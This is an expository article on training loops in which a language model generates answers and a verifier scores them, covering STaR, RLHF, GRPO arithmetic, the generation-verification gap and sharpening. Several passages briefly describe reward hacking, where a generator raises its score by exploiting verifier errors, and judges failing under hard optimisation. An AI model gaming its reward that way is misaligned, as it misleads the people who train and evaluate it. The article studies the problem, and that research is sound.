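# When does an AI model improve by checking its own outputs? Generators and verifiers in training

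## How training by generating and scoring works

In training by generating and scoring, a model produces candidate answers to a task, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Methods of this kind include reinforcement learning from human feedback, self-play in board games, debate between models, and fine-tuning on filtered outputs. The model that produces the candidates is called the *generator*, and whatever scores them is called the *verifier*. The verifier can be a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line, a suite of software tests, a second model trained to predict what people prefer, or the generator itself, prompted to grade its own work. Developers usually run this *generate-and-score loop* of sampling, scoring and updating for many rounds.

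Researchers often call such loops "self-improvement", and they use the term loosely. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, apply it to any loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even if a teacher model or an outside verifier supplies the scores. In the stricter case of a *closed loop*, the model in training produces every score, without an answer key, tool or outside judge. Some loops make a model much better, while others stall after a few rounds or make it worse, and researchers disagree about why.

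### Origins: expert iteration and STaR

This pattern predates large language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced *expert iteration* and tried it on the board game Hex. A slow tree search (the "expert") looks ahead through possible continuations and finds better moves than a fast neural network (the "apprentice") would pick on its own. The network learns to imitate the search, then guides the next search. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi with the same structure. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes both systems as approximate policy iteration, in which search improves on the current policy (the rule for choosing actions) and the network learns the improvement.

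*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to written reasoning. The researchers started with a set of questions with known answers, a few worked examples, and GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for every question. The researchers kept only the samples with correct final answers and fine-tuned the original model on them, meaning they trained it further on this smaller, chosen dataset. They then repeated the process with the new model until performance levelled off.

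This loop eventually runs out of new problems to learn from, because a problem that the model never solves contributes no training examples. They addressed this by showing the model the correct answer, having it write reasoning that leads there, and training on the result as if there had been no hint. The model then scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. But in preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that giving the hint led to many more solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning, which an answer key cannot detect.

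### One round, and the formula behind it

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and assigns a probability $p(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. A round begins by sampling several responses to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. The verifier then gives each one a score $s(x,y)$. Finally the update shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, write the target of that shift as

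$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\cdot w\big(s(x,y)\big),$$

where $w$ turns a score into a weight that is never negative, and $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. If one response gets twice the weight of another, its odds against the other double. A response with zero probability under the old model still has zero probability afterwards, whatever its score would have been. This is why *coverage*, the probability that the starting model gives to good answers, matters so much in theories of the loop.

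Methods differ mainly in the choice of $w$. Under *rejection sampling* the weight is 1 if the score reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise, so the model is fine-tuned only on the samples that pass. STaR does this by keeping samples whose final answer matches an answer key. Singh and colleagues' ReST-EM also uses rejection sampling, with many random samples per problem. They derive the procedure from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between reweighting the data and refitting the model. ReST-EM draws its samples from the latest model but always fine-tunes the original one, which keeps the result from specialising too much in the training tasks.

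The other common weight is exponential, and it comes from *KL-regularised reinforcement learning*. Here the aim is to maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the old model:

$$\text{average score} \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Let $p^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p_{\text{old}}\cdot e^{s/\beta}$. The objective can be rewritten as a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$, which is largest when $p = p^*$, so the weight is $w(s) = e^{s/\beta}$. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the update multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

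The two weights are closely related. According to a lemma that *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) treats as folklore, accepting each sample with probability $e^{(s - s_{\max})/\beta}$, where $s_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the score, yields exact samples from the KL-regularised optimum. When $\beta$ is small, almost all samples are rejected, so practitioners often take the best of $N$ samples instead. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) treats reinforcement learning, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and best-of-$N$ fine-tuning as different ways to fit the same kind of target. One could also skip training and search among samples for every new question, whereas fine-tuning does that search once, in advance.

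In practice, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters so that each sampled response becomes more likely in proportion to its reward, without ever writing out the target explicitly. When rewards are 0 or 1, wrong samples contribute nothing to the update, which is why Zelikman and colleagues could describe STaR as an approximation to reinforcement learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) builds on the same likelihood interpretation to put reinforcement learning and ordinary next-word training in one framework.

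Newer algorithms also make wrong answers less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) works out the resulting values when rewards are 0 or 1. If 40% of the group is right, each right response gets +1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. At 90% right, the values are +0.33 and −3, so each of the rare failures has nine times the weight of a success. If every response gets the same verdict, all the values are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

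The result also depends on which model the penalty refers to. In some loops, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model from the previous round, so the changes compound. In GRPO as Mroueh analyses it, the penalty always refers to one fixed reference model, and the success rate converges to a level above the reference model's but not necessarily near 100%. With a starting rate of 40% and $\beta = 5$, the formula gives a success rate that settles at about 50%, even though every reward is correct. With the same starting rate and $\beta = 1$, it passes 95% in the third round.

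### Who generates, and what scores

The five best-known versions of the loop differ mostly in where the score comes from.

| Method | Generator | Verifier | What the update changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-style filtered fine-tuning | A language model that writes reasoning and an answer | An answer key, applied to the final answer | The language model, fine-tuned on accepted samples |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | A language model that responds to users' prompts | A reward model trained on human comparisons | The language model; also the reward model, if people keep comparing new outputs |
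| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | A language model that solves checkable tasks | A program that compares answers with a key, runs tests or checks a constraint | The language model |
| Self-play, as in AlphaZero | A network with tree search, playing both sides | The rules of the game, which settle who won | The network's choice of moves and its estimates of who is winning |
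| Debate | Models that argue against each other | A judge, human or model, who picks a winner | The debaters |

In RLHF the verifier is a trained model, and it makes mistakes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the usual method. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to earn a higher reward, with a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation. When reward models were tested on contractors whose rankings had not been used to train them, their predictions were right 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward models could hardly have done much better.

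That penalty guards against *reward hacking*, in which the generator raises its score by exploiting the verifier's errors without improving its work. RLVR, which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, replaces the reward model with a program and is thought to be less prone to this. But Mroueh cites experiments from the Tulu 3 project in which reward hacking still occurred when a program checked constraints on the output and the KL penalty was weak. Where no answer key exists, some developers use a model as the judge in the training loop and still call this verification.

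Self-play and debate add an opponent that changes along with the generator. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems stronger than the people who judge them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes the hope that models pitted against each other will break a hard question down until a judge can handle what is left.

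### The generation-verification gap

To say whether a round helped, one needs a measure of true quality that is separate from the verifier's score. Write $Q(p)$ for the average true quality of a model's responses, as an *oracle* would measure it, meaning a scorer assumed to be always right. The *generation-verification gap*, in Song and colleagues' definition, is

$$\text{gap} = Q(\text{old model, reweighted by the verifier's scores}) - Q(\text{old model}).$$

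No training has happened yet at this point. The gap measures how much better the outputs become if one merely selects among them with this verifier. (Other authors use the same phrase more loosely, for any problem on which checking is simpler than producing.)

Training then tries to turn the reweighted distribution into an actual model, and it may fall short. Suppose that the quality of the trained model differs from that of its target by at most $\varepsilon$. The change in quality over the round is the distance from the old model to the target, which is the gap, plus the distance from the target to the trained model, which is no worse than $-\varepsilon$. Hence

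$$Q(p_{\text{new}}) - Q(p_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; \text{gap} - \varepsilon .$$

The right-hand side is positive only if three conditions hold. The old model's outputs must vary in quality, since a model that gives one fixed response per prompt leaves nothing to select. The scores must be informative, so that better responses tend to get higher weights. The update must also be faithful, which keeps $\varepsilon$ small. The first two conditions combine for a single prompt, where the gap equals the covariance between weight and true quality, divided by the average weight. If either weight or quality is constant, the covariance is zero.

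Song and colleagues measure the gap instead of comparing test scores before and after training because a fine-tuned model can score higher than its training target for uninteresting reasons. If a benchmark requires answers in a certain format, fine-tuning teaches the format and the score rises while the underlying answers stay the same. They also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement, because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. The measured gap varies widely with the model and the task, and is sometimes zero or negative.

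### A worked example

Suppose a generator answers a prompt correctly 40% of the time. The verifier accepts 80% of right answers (its *true positive rate*) and 30% of wrong ones (its *false positive rate*). Out of 100 samples, 40 are right and 60 are wrong. The verifier accepts 32 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones, so 32 of the 50 accepted samples (64%) are right. The gap between the accuracy of the accepted samples and the generator's original accuracy is 24 percentage points, and a faithful update produces a generator that is right 64% of the time.

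Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. The odds start at 40 to 60 and become 64 to 36 after one round. If the error rates stay fixed, a second round raises the share of right answers to about 83%, and a third to about 93%. Filtering helps only if the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate. When the two are equal, the accepted samples are right as often as the rejected ones. If the verifier instead accepts 30% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, one round lowers the generator's accuracy from 40% to 20%.

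The difference between the two rates is *Youden's J*, which is 0.5 in the example and zero when the verdicts carry no information. For this kind of filter,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\times J}{\text{share of samples accepted}},$$

where $p$ is the generator's success rate. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for $J$. A verifier that rejects nine candidates in ten at random agrees with the truth 58% of the time here, simply because most candidates are wrong, and its filter achieves nothing. One that accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones agrees with the truth only 56% of the time, yet it lifts the generator to about 47%.

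The figures of 83% and 93% generously assume that the verifier makes independent mistakes each round. If it instead always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one faithful round the generator produces only answers that the verifier accepts. Both acceptance rates rise to 100%, $J$ falls to zero and the success rate stays at 64%. Real loops lie somewhere between these cases, and error rates change as the model does. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances once the generator adapts to its verdicts. How much error training can tolerate therefore depends on how the verifier's errors repeat and change between rounds, as well as on the starting rates.

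Hard problems cause trouble even when the verifier's error rates stay the same. If the generator answers a prompt correctly once in a hundred tries, the same verifier accepts on average 0.8 right answers and 29.7 wrong ones per 100 samples, so 97% of the new training data is wrong. $J$ is still 0.5 and the odds of a correct answer still improve by the same factor, but they start very low. *NOVA* (2026) describes this as a contamination trap, in which even a small false positive rate lets errors dominate what the loop newly accepts as new correct results become rarer.

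### Success over many attempts

The example used a single prompt. Over many prompts, two generators can have the same average accuracy but differ in whether a verifier can improve them by reweighting their answers. Suppose one solves each of 100 problems 40% of the time, and the other always solves the same 40 and never the remaining 60. Both average 40%, but a verifier can't improve the second, because its answers to any given problem are all right or all wrong.

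A measure called *pass@k* tells the two apart. It is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With ten attempts the first generator reaches about 99%, while the second stays at 40%. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the standard way to estimate it: draw $n$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average

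$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ are all wrong. They also noted that pass@k is the score one would get if an oracle chose the best of the $k$ samples, so it marks the ceiling for any verifier that selects among them.

Their results show how far below that ceiling a weaker verifier can fall. Codex-S, a model fine-tuned to write short Python functions, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample each. When the researchers drew 100 samples per problem and used the model's own confidence as the verifier, keeping the sample with the highest average log-probability, it solved 44.5%. Using unit tests to choose from the same samples raised the figure to 77.5%.

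### Where could the improvement come from?

The arithmetic explains how a good verifier helps, but not how a model can be a good verifier of its own work. The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem from information theory, seems to rule out any gain when a model checks itself. It concerns mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $Z$ comes from $Y$ by a process with no further access to $X$, then $Z$ cannot carry more information about $X$ than $Y$ did.

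*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies this to a training loop. Let $X$ be the capability that the model is meant to acquire and $P_t$ the model's parameters at round $t$. The model generates data $Q_t$ from its parameters and some random noise, and the next parameters depend only on $P_t$ and $Q_t$. Since $Q_t$ holds nothing about $X$ that was not in $P_t$,

$$I(X; P_{t+1}) \;\le\; I(X; P_t, Q_t) \;=\; I(X; P_t).$$

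Letting the model grade its own samples adds no information, because the grades also come from $P_t$ and noise. An answer key does add information, at most one bit for each right-or-wrong verdict. The same reasoning makes the success of RLHF puzzling. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that passing human preference data through a reward model can only lose information, yet this two-stage method regularly beats training directly on the same data.

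The theorem is correct, but it doesn't account for computation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use AlphaZero to show the difficulty. Its inputs were the rules of the games and a short learning algorithm, with no human games, so by the usual measure its large trained network holds almost no information. They propose measuring what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and under that measure computation can create information. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) keeps the classical definition and distinguishes more search, which can make the consequences of existing data easier to reach, from observation or independent verification, which adds new information.

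Researchers have proposed four main explanations for where the improvement comes from. The first is that checking is easier than producing, so a simple verifier can be obtained before a good generator and then guide the search for one. Swamy and colleagues found more support for this than for any rival explanation they tested. The second is *sharpening*, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) defend in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. On this view, the loop creates no knowledge and only moves probability towards answers that the model already rates highly but seldom produces. The third, more sceptical explanation is that the improvement comes from outside information, which enters through answer keys, tests and proof checkers. In a survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) found that demonstrated improvement was stronger where the verifier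 was stronger, with formal proof checkers at the strong end and a model's assessment of itself at the weak end. The fourth, from self-play and debate, is that an opponent that improves along with the model keeps exposing weaknesses that a fixed check would stop catching.

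## The case that checking is easier than producing

The simplest explanation for improvement is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid in a minute or two, though completing it may have taken an hour. The difference can be far larger for mathematical proofs. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical counterexamples to a generalised Riemann hypothesis, do not exist. Number theorists had looked for a proof for decades. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), reported that Ben Green of Oxford then shortened the argument to five pages, which an expert can check in a few hours. If a model can likewise recognise a good answer more easily than it can write one, it can improve by selecting among its own attempts.

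### What complexity theory leaves open

Computer scientists know this asymmetry from the P versus NP problem. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it. The closest result so far is an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which AI systems proved in November 2026. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

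Even a proof of P ≠ NP would settle little about neural networks. It would concern the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, but models mostly handle typical cases of moderate size. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI already delivers most of the good things people expected from P = NP. Training may also never find a short checking program even if one exists, and many tasks, such as writing a good summary, have no exact check.

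One experiment shows the asymmetry inside a network. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter language model to prefer valid cycles to invalid ones, using the model's own probabilities as scores. On new graphs, the model ranked the valid cycle higher in 99.3% of pairs, but it generated no valid cycles, even for the graphs it had trained on.

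They also prove that a model can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while its total probability of answering correctly rises by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. The score here is $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives a response after training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before. With $\delta = \beta$ the factor is about 2.7, so a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly can stay below three in a billion.

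### Wei's "verifier's law"

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei predicted from this asymmetry that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He considers a task more verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument the same year, calling verifiability the most predictive feature of what a neural network can learn to do well.

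Some tasks are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and testing a new diet would take years, far longer than proposing one. But Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to grade a competition problem, and a good set of tests lets a programmer check code without reading it. A model can sometimes do this preparation. In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model wrote either programs that check answers or the answers themselves. Reinforcement learning progressed faster when the rewards came from the checking programs than when they came from the model's answers, although both kinds of reward contained errors.

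"Proportional" is a loose word, since Wei gives no unit for either quantity. The main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. Wei also notes that benchmarks are less likely to become popular if they are hard to verify, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. An answer key makes checking easy because somebody has already solved the problem, which fits the sceptical view that the improvement comes from outside information.

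Easy checking doesn't guarantee improvement either. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 tasks in which a model diagnoses a failed AI training run and a program grades the diagnosis. Once the model had been fine-tuned on demonstrations, reinforcement learning against the grader added 0.22 points, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.33 points on tasks unlike the training ones. The run was short, at 60 steps, but they suggest a more basic cause. The fine-tuned model mostly repeated the same mistake in every sample, so there were few differences for the grader to reward.

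### Why a reward model should add nothing

RLHF gives a cleaner test, because a theorem implies that a verifier should bring no benefit there. *Offline* training skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of responses to favour the ones people preferred. The standard method is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Online* training is the usual two-stage RLHF method, in which a reward model scores fresh samples.

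Both methods can use the same statistical model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the online method $r$ is the reward model. In the simplest version of the offline method, $r(y)$ is $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, the log-probability that the language model gives the response. Swamy and colleagues suppose that these two families contain exactly the same functions, that every optimisation succeeds and has one solution, and that the reinforcement learning step maximises average reward plus entropy, a bonus for variety. Both fits then minimise the same loss over the same functions, so they find the same one:

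$$\hat r(y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x).$$

The best model for a reward $\hat r$ under this objective has probabilities proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)}$, which is $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ again. Training through the reward model therefore produces the same model as direct maximum likelihood, regardless of the amount of data. With a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus, the online method reaches the same solution as DPO, provided that the best policies lie within the family being searched.

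The two families are close in practice, since developers often build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer, but the prediction still fails. Swamy and colleagues trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They used the same starting model, preference data and DPO loss for online and offline training, so that only the training pairs differed. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst. Judged by GPT-4o, online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline training, and the gap hardly changed when they reduced the preference data. Training with a reward model also improved a language model that had already been trained offline on the same preferences.

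### The rival explanations

They considered five other explanations for the lead:

- Fresh samples might be valuable in themselves. But by the data-processing inequality they add no information about human preferences.
- Offline training might fail to keep the model close enough to its starting point. Both methods here used the same regulariser, and in earlier work an explicit KL penalty did not fully close the gap.
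- Online training might be an easier optimisation problem, with redundant samples acting like extra filled-in squares in a Sudoku. If so, more of them should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. The online method still improved on the offline model when all the data came from a single model.
- Reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar responses. They did, but they also predicted held-out preferences of the familiar kind better, which leaves the original puzzle in place.

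The rival explanations may still contribute to the lead, but they do not easily account for all of it. The argument against the fresh-samples explanation is not backed by an experiment.

### A simple verifier narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues propose that the theorem fails in practice because, even when the two families are equal, as it assumes, a verifier can be easier to learn than a generator. They give the example of a maze, where recognising a good route only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every square. If the true reward is simple, and neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, then fitting a reward model will tend to find a simple one. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the generators that are optimal for some simple reward model, while offline training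 searches all generators.

A further theorem makes this precise. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ be a set of simple reward models, and let $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ be the set of generators that are each optimal for some model in $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$. If the reinforcement learning step loses nothing, the online method finds the maximum-likelihood generator within $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$. Offline training could do equally well if restricted to the same set, but nobody knows how to impose that restriction directly.

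A reward model can be easier to learn than a generator, even though each reward model corresponds to one generator, because getting from the reward model to the generator takes work. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the score it gives each possible next token must reflect the value of every way the response could continue, whereas a reward model only scores the finished response. A generator trained offline therefore has to learn the results of planning ahead, while the online method leaves that planning to reinforcement learning.

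Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* by counting the styles of answering that are compatible with a single rule about what is correct. For ten questions with three acceptable answers each, there are $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, such styles, even if one counts only those that choose evenly among some of the acceptable answers. They prove that maximum likelihood, which is used to copy the demonstrator's style, can fail where another learner succeeds by assuming only that the rule is simple. The number of demonstrations this learner needs doesn't depend on how many answers are acceptable.

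### Shrinking the gap

If this hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage when checking is no easier than producing. Swamy and colleagues first looked for signs that checking summaries was easier than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the generator picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the generator, and a larger one did no better. More recently, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter verifier beat fine-tuning on the outputs of a 120-billion-parameter model, which also suggests that checking is easier.

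They then removed the asymmetry in two ways. First, they had the model write two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, and online training gained only about 1 percentage point. Second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A perfect verifier for this task must contain every reference summary, and a generator with the same information could copy them out. Online training's advantage disappeared in this experiment, although further offline training still raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached its ceiling.

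These are the most persuasive results in the paper, because the hypothesis predicted them and they could have gone the other way. Other explanations are possible, though. Two-word outputs leave fewer candidates to choose from, which would reduce the benefit of any verifier. And if the reward model could not learn the reference summaries, it would rank samples badly, and online training would then fail under almost any theory of why it usually works. The experiments also cover only one main task and fairly small models. Finally, the hypothesis implies that online training's lead should vanish with unlimited preference data, but the dataset was too small to test this.

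Razin and colleagues also dispute Swamy and colleagues' explanation of another result. Swamy and colleagues had found that scores taken from a language model's own probabilities predict preferences less well than a separate scoring layer does, and they blamed the burden of learning to generate. But the Hamiltonian cycle model learned to verify without learning to generate. Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness to reliance on particular words. After training on statements of agreement and disagreement, both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly, but on paraphrases the separate scoring layer stayed at 100% while the scores from probabilities fell to about 2%. Checking may still be easier than producing, but this difference between reward models is weak evidence for it.

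### Verify to Amplify

A verifier can help much more when it checks each step of a long piece of reasoning. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) calls a generator *α-good* on a problem if, whenever its steps so far are correct, its next step is correct with probability at least $\alpha$. Over $L$ steps, such a generator may produce a fully correct solution with probability only $\alpha^L$, which is about one in a million for $\alpha = 0.5$ and $L = 20$.

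Now suppose that a perfect verifier checks each step before the next one begins, and the generator tries again after a rejection. Each step takes two attempts on average, so a full solution takes about 40. With a limit of 16 attempts per step, the chance of getting stuck at any step is about 0.03%. The success rate rises from one in a million to more than 99.9%, because an error means redoing one step instead of the whole solution. The gain grows exponentially with the length of the reasoning, but it doesn't compound over training rounds, and the generator itself never changes. Being α-good is a demanding condition, since a generator with no chance of getting even one necessary step right fails it for every positive $\alpha$. A group of generators can meet it together if at least one of them is good enough at each step.

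The actual verifier is imperfect and has to be learned. It judges the generator's steps on training problems, an expert labels the same steps, and the verifier updates when it was wrong. Balcan and colleagues assume that at least one verifier in the class always agrees with the expert. With a million candidates, the learner can follow the majority vote and discard every candidate that turns out wrong. Each mistake by the majority eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. This limit depends on how complex the verifiers are, regardless of how complex the generator is.

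Suppose that the learning method makes at most $M_s$ false acceptances and $M_c$ false rejections on any sequence of examples. Given enough training problems for a chosen error level $\varepsilon$, the combined system satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{wrong solution}) \le \varepsilon_s, \qquad P(\text{“I don't know”}) \le (1-\gamma) + \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s + \delta,$$

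where $\gamma$ is the share of problems on which the generator is α-good, and $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_c$ divide $\varepsilon$ in proportion to $M_s$ and $M_c$. With $M_s = 1$, $M_c = 9$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the system gives a wrong solution at most 0.5% of the time and abstains at most 16% of the time. Insisting on no false acceptances at all can be expensive. For some classes of a million verifiers, it forces up to 999,999 false rejections during training.

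### When verifier and generator share mistakes

The main objection is that a verifier may be wrong in the same places as the generator. Both often start from the same model and learn from the same data, as they did in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. If both have learned the same misconception, the verifier approves the error whenever the generator makes it, and training reinforces it. Youden's $J$ could be high on a general test set but close to zero on the generator's own answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) goes further and argues that every learned judge fails once a generator optimises against it hard enough.

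A generator and a verifier trained on the same data can still make different errors. The reward model in the summarisation experiments improved a generator that had already learned from the same preferences, which it could not have done if both made the same errors. The paraphrase test shows how much errors can differ even between two reward models with the same starting network and data. A verifier also doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be useful. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a verifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality picked the candidate it scored highest out of 4,096 and achieved 50.2% of a perfect verifier's gain. But the errors in that simulation were random, unlike those caused by a misconception that the generator and verifier share.

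Balcan and colleagues offer a stronger remedy, training the verifier on the situations that its own verdicts create. They construct a generator that starts proposing a certain bad step only after the verifier has wrongly rejected a good one. An expert verifier never makes that mistake, so transcripts made with one never contain this situation, and a verifier that learns only from them doesn't learn to handle it. With $m$ training problems and a class of complexity $d$, such a verifier must either reject correct work at a constant rate or accept incorrect work at a rate of at least order $d/m$. Interactive training lowers the rate of false acceptances to about $1/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

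This works because an expert corrects the verifier wherever it goes wrong, including where it agrees with the generator. A fixed dataset can replace the expert if each problem has only a few correct solutions and the dataset lists them all, since a program can then label any step by looking it up. The corrections still come from outside both models, so this remedy is not available in a closed loop.

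## The case that self-checking only brings out what a model already knows

Models sometimes improve by training on their own samples, even when nothing outside the model checks those samples or corrects the verifier. Huang and colleagues attribute this to sharpening, in which the model learns to produce directly the answers it would otherwise find by generating many samples and choosing the ones it rates highest. On this account, checking an answer is still easier than producing one, but the verifier has learned nothing about the task that the generator hasn't, because they are the same model.

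They call a score that a model computes for its own outputs a *self-reward*, and they define sharpening as any process that shifts the model towards responses with a higher self-reward. The score could be a grade that the model gives when prompted to act as a judge, or the share of its other samples that reach the same answer. Their theorems use the simplest choice, the log-probability of the whole response under the starting model:

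$$r_{\text{self}}(x,y) = \log p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x).$$

### Easy to score, hard to maximise

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model can score a given response in one pass. Finding the most likely response is much harder, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. *Greedy decoding*, which takes the most likely token at each step, can miss the most likely response. Suppose a response starts with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4, and that A has ten equally likely continuations while B has only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a response with probability 0.06, although the response that starts with B has probability 0.4. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely response if that response has a probability above one half, and that it can fail otherwise.

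They also prove that finding the likeliest response is NP-hard, so a fast method that always worked would solve every problem in NP quickly. For the proof, they construct a simple token-by-token model whose likeliest response solves a known NP-hard problem: dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Sampling from this model and scoring its responses are both fast. The result concerns the worst case, and the likeliest response of a real model may be easier to find.

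### Two ways to save the search

The first of their two algorithms draws $N$ responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and fine-tunes the model on the kept responses. This is best-of-$N$ fine-tuning with the model's own likelihood as the verifier.

The second is KL-regularised reinforcement learning with the self-reward as the score. The exponential weight $e^{s/\beta}$ then becomes $p_{\text{old}}^{1/\beta}$, and the target is

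$$p^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, training squares every probability and rescales the results, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the most likely response.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, point out that power sampling, which involves no training, has the same target. It takes far more computation than the usual way of making a model more decisive, which is to lower the *temperature* and so raise each next-token probability to a power separately. The two methods can also favor different responses. In the example above, applying a fourth power token by token makes A about five times as likely as B. Applying it to whole responses makes B almost 200 times as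 likely as A, because A's probability is split among ten continuations. A method that uses only next-token probabilities cannot account for this split. Tomihari and Sato therefore run power sampling once on a set of training problems and fine-tune the model on its output.

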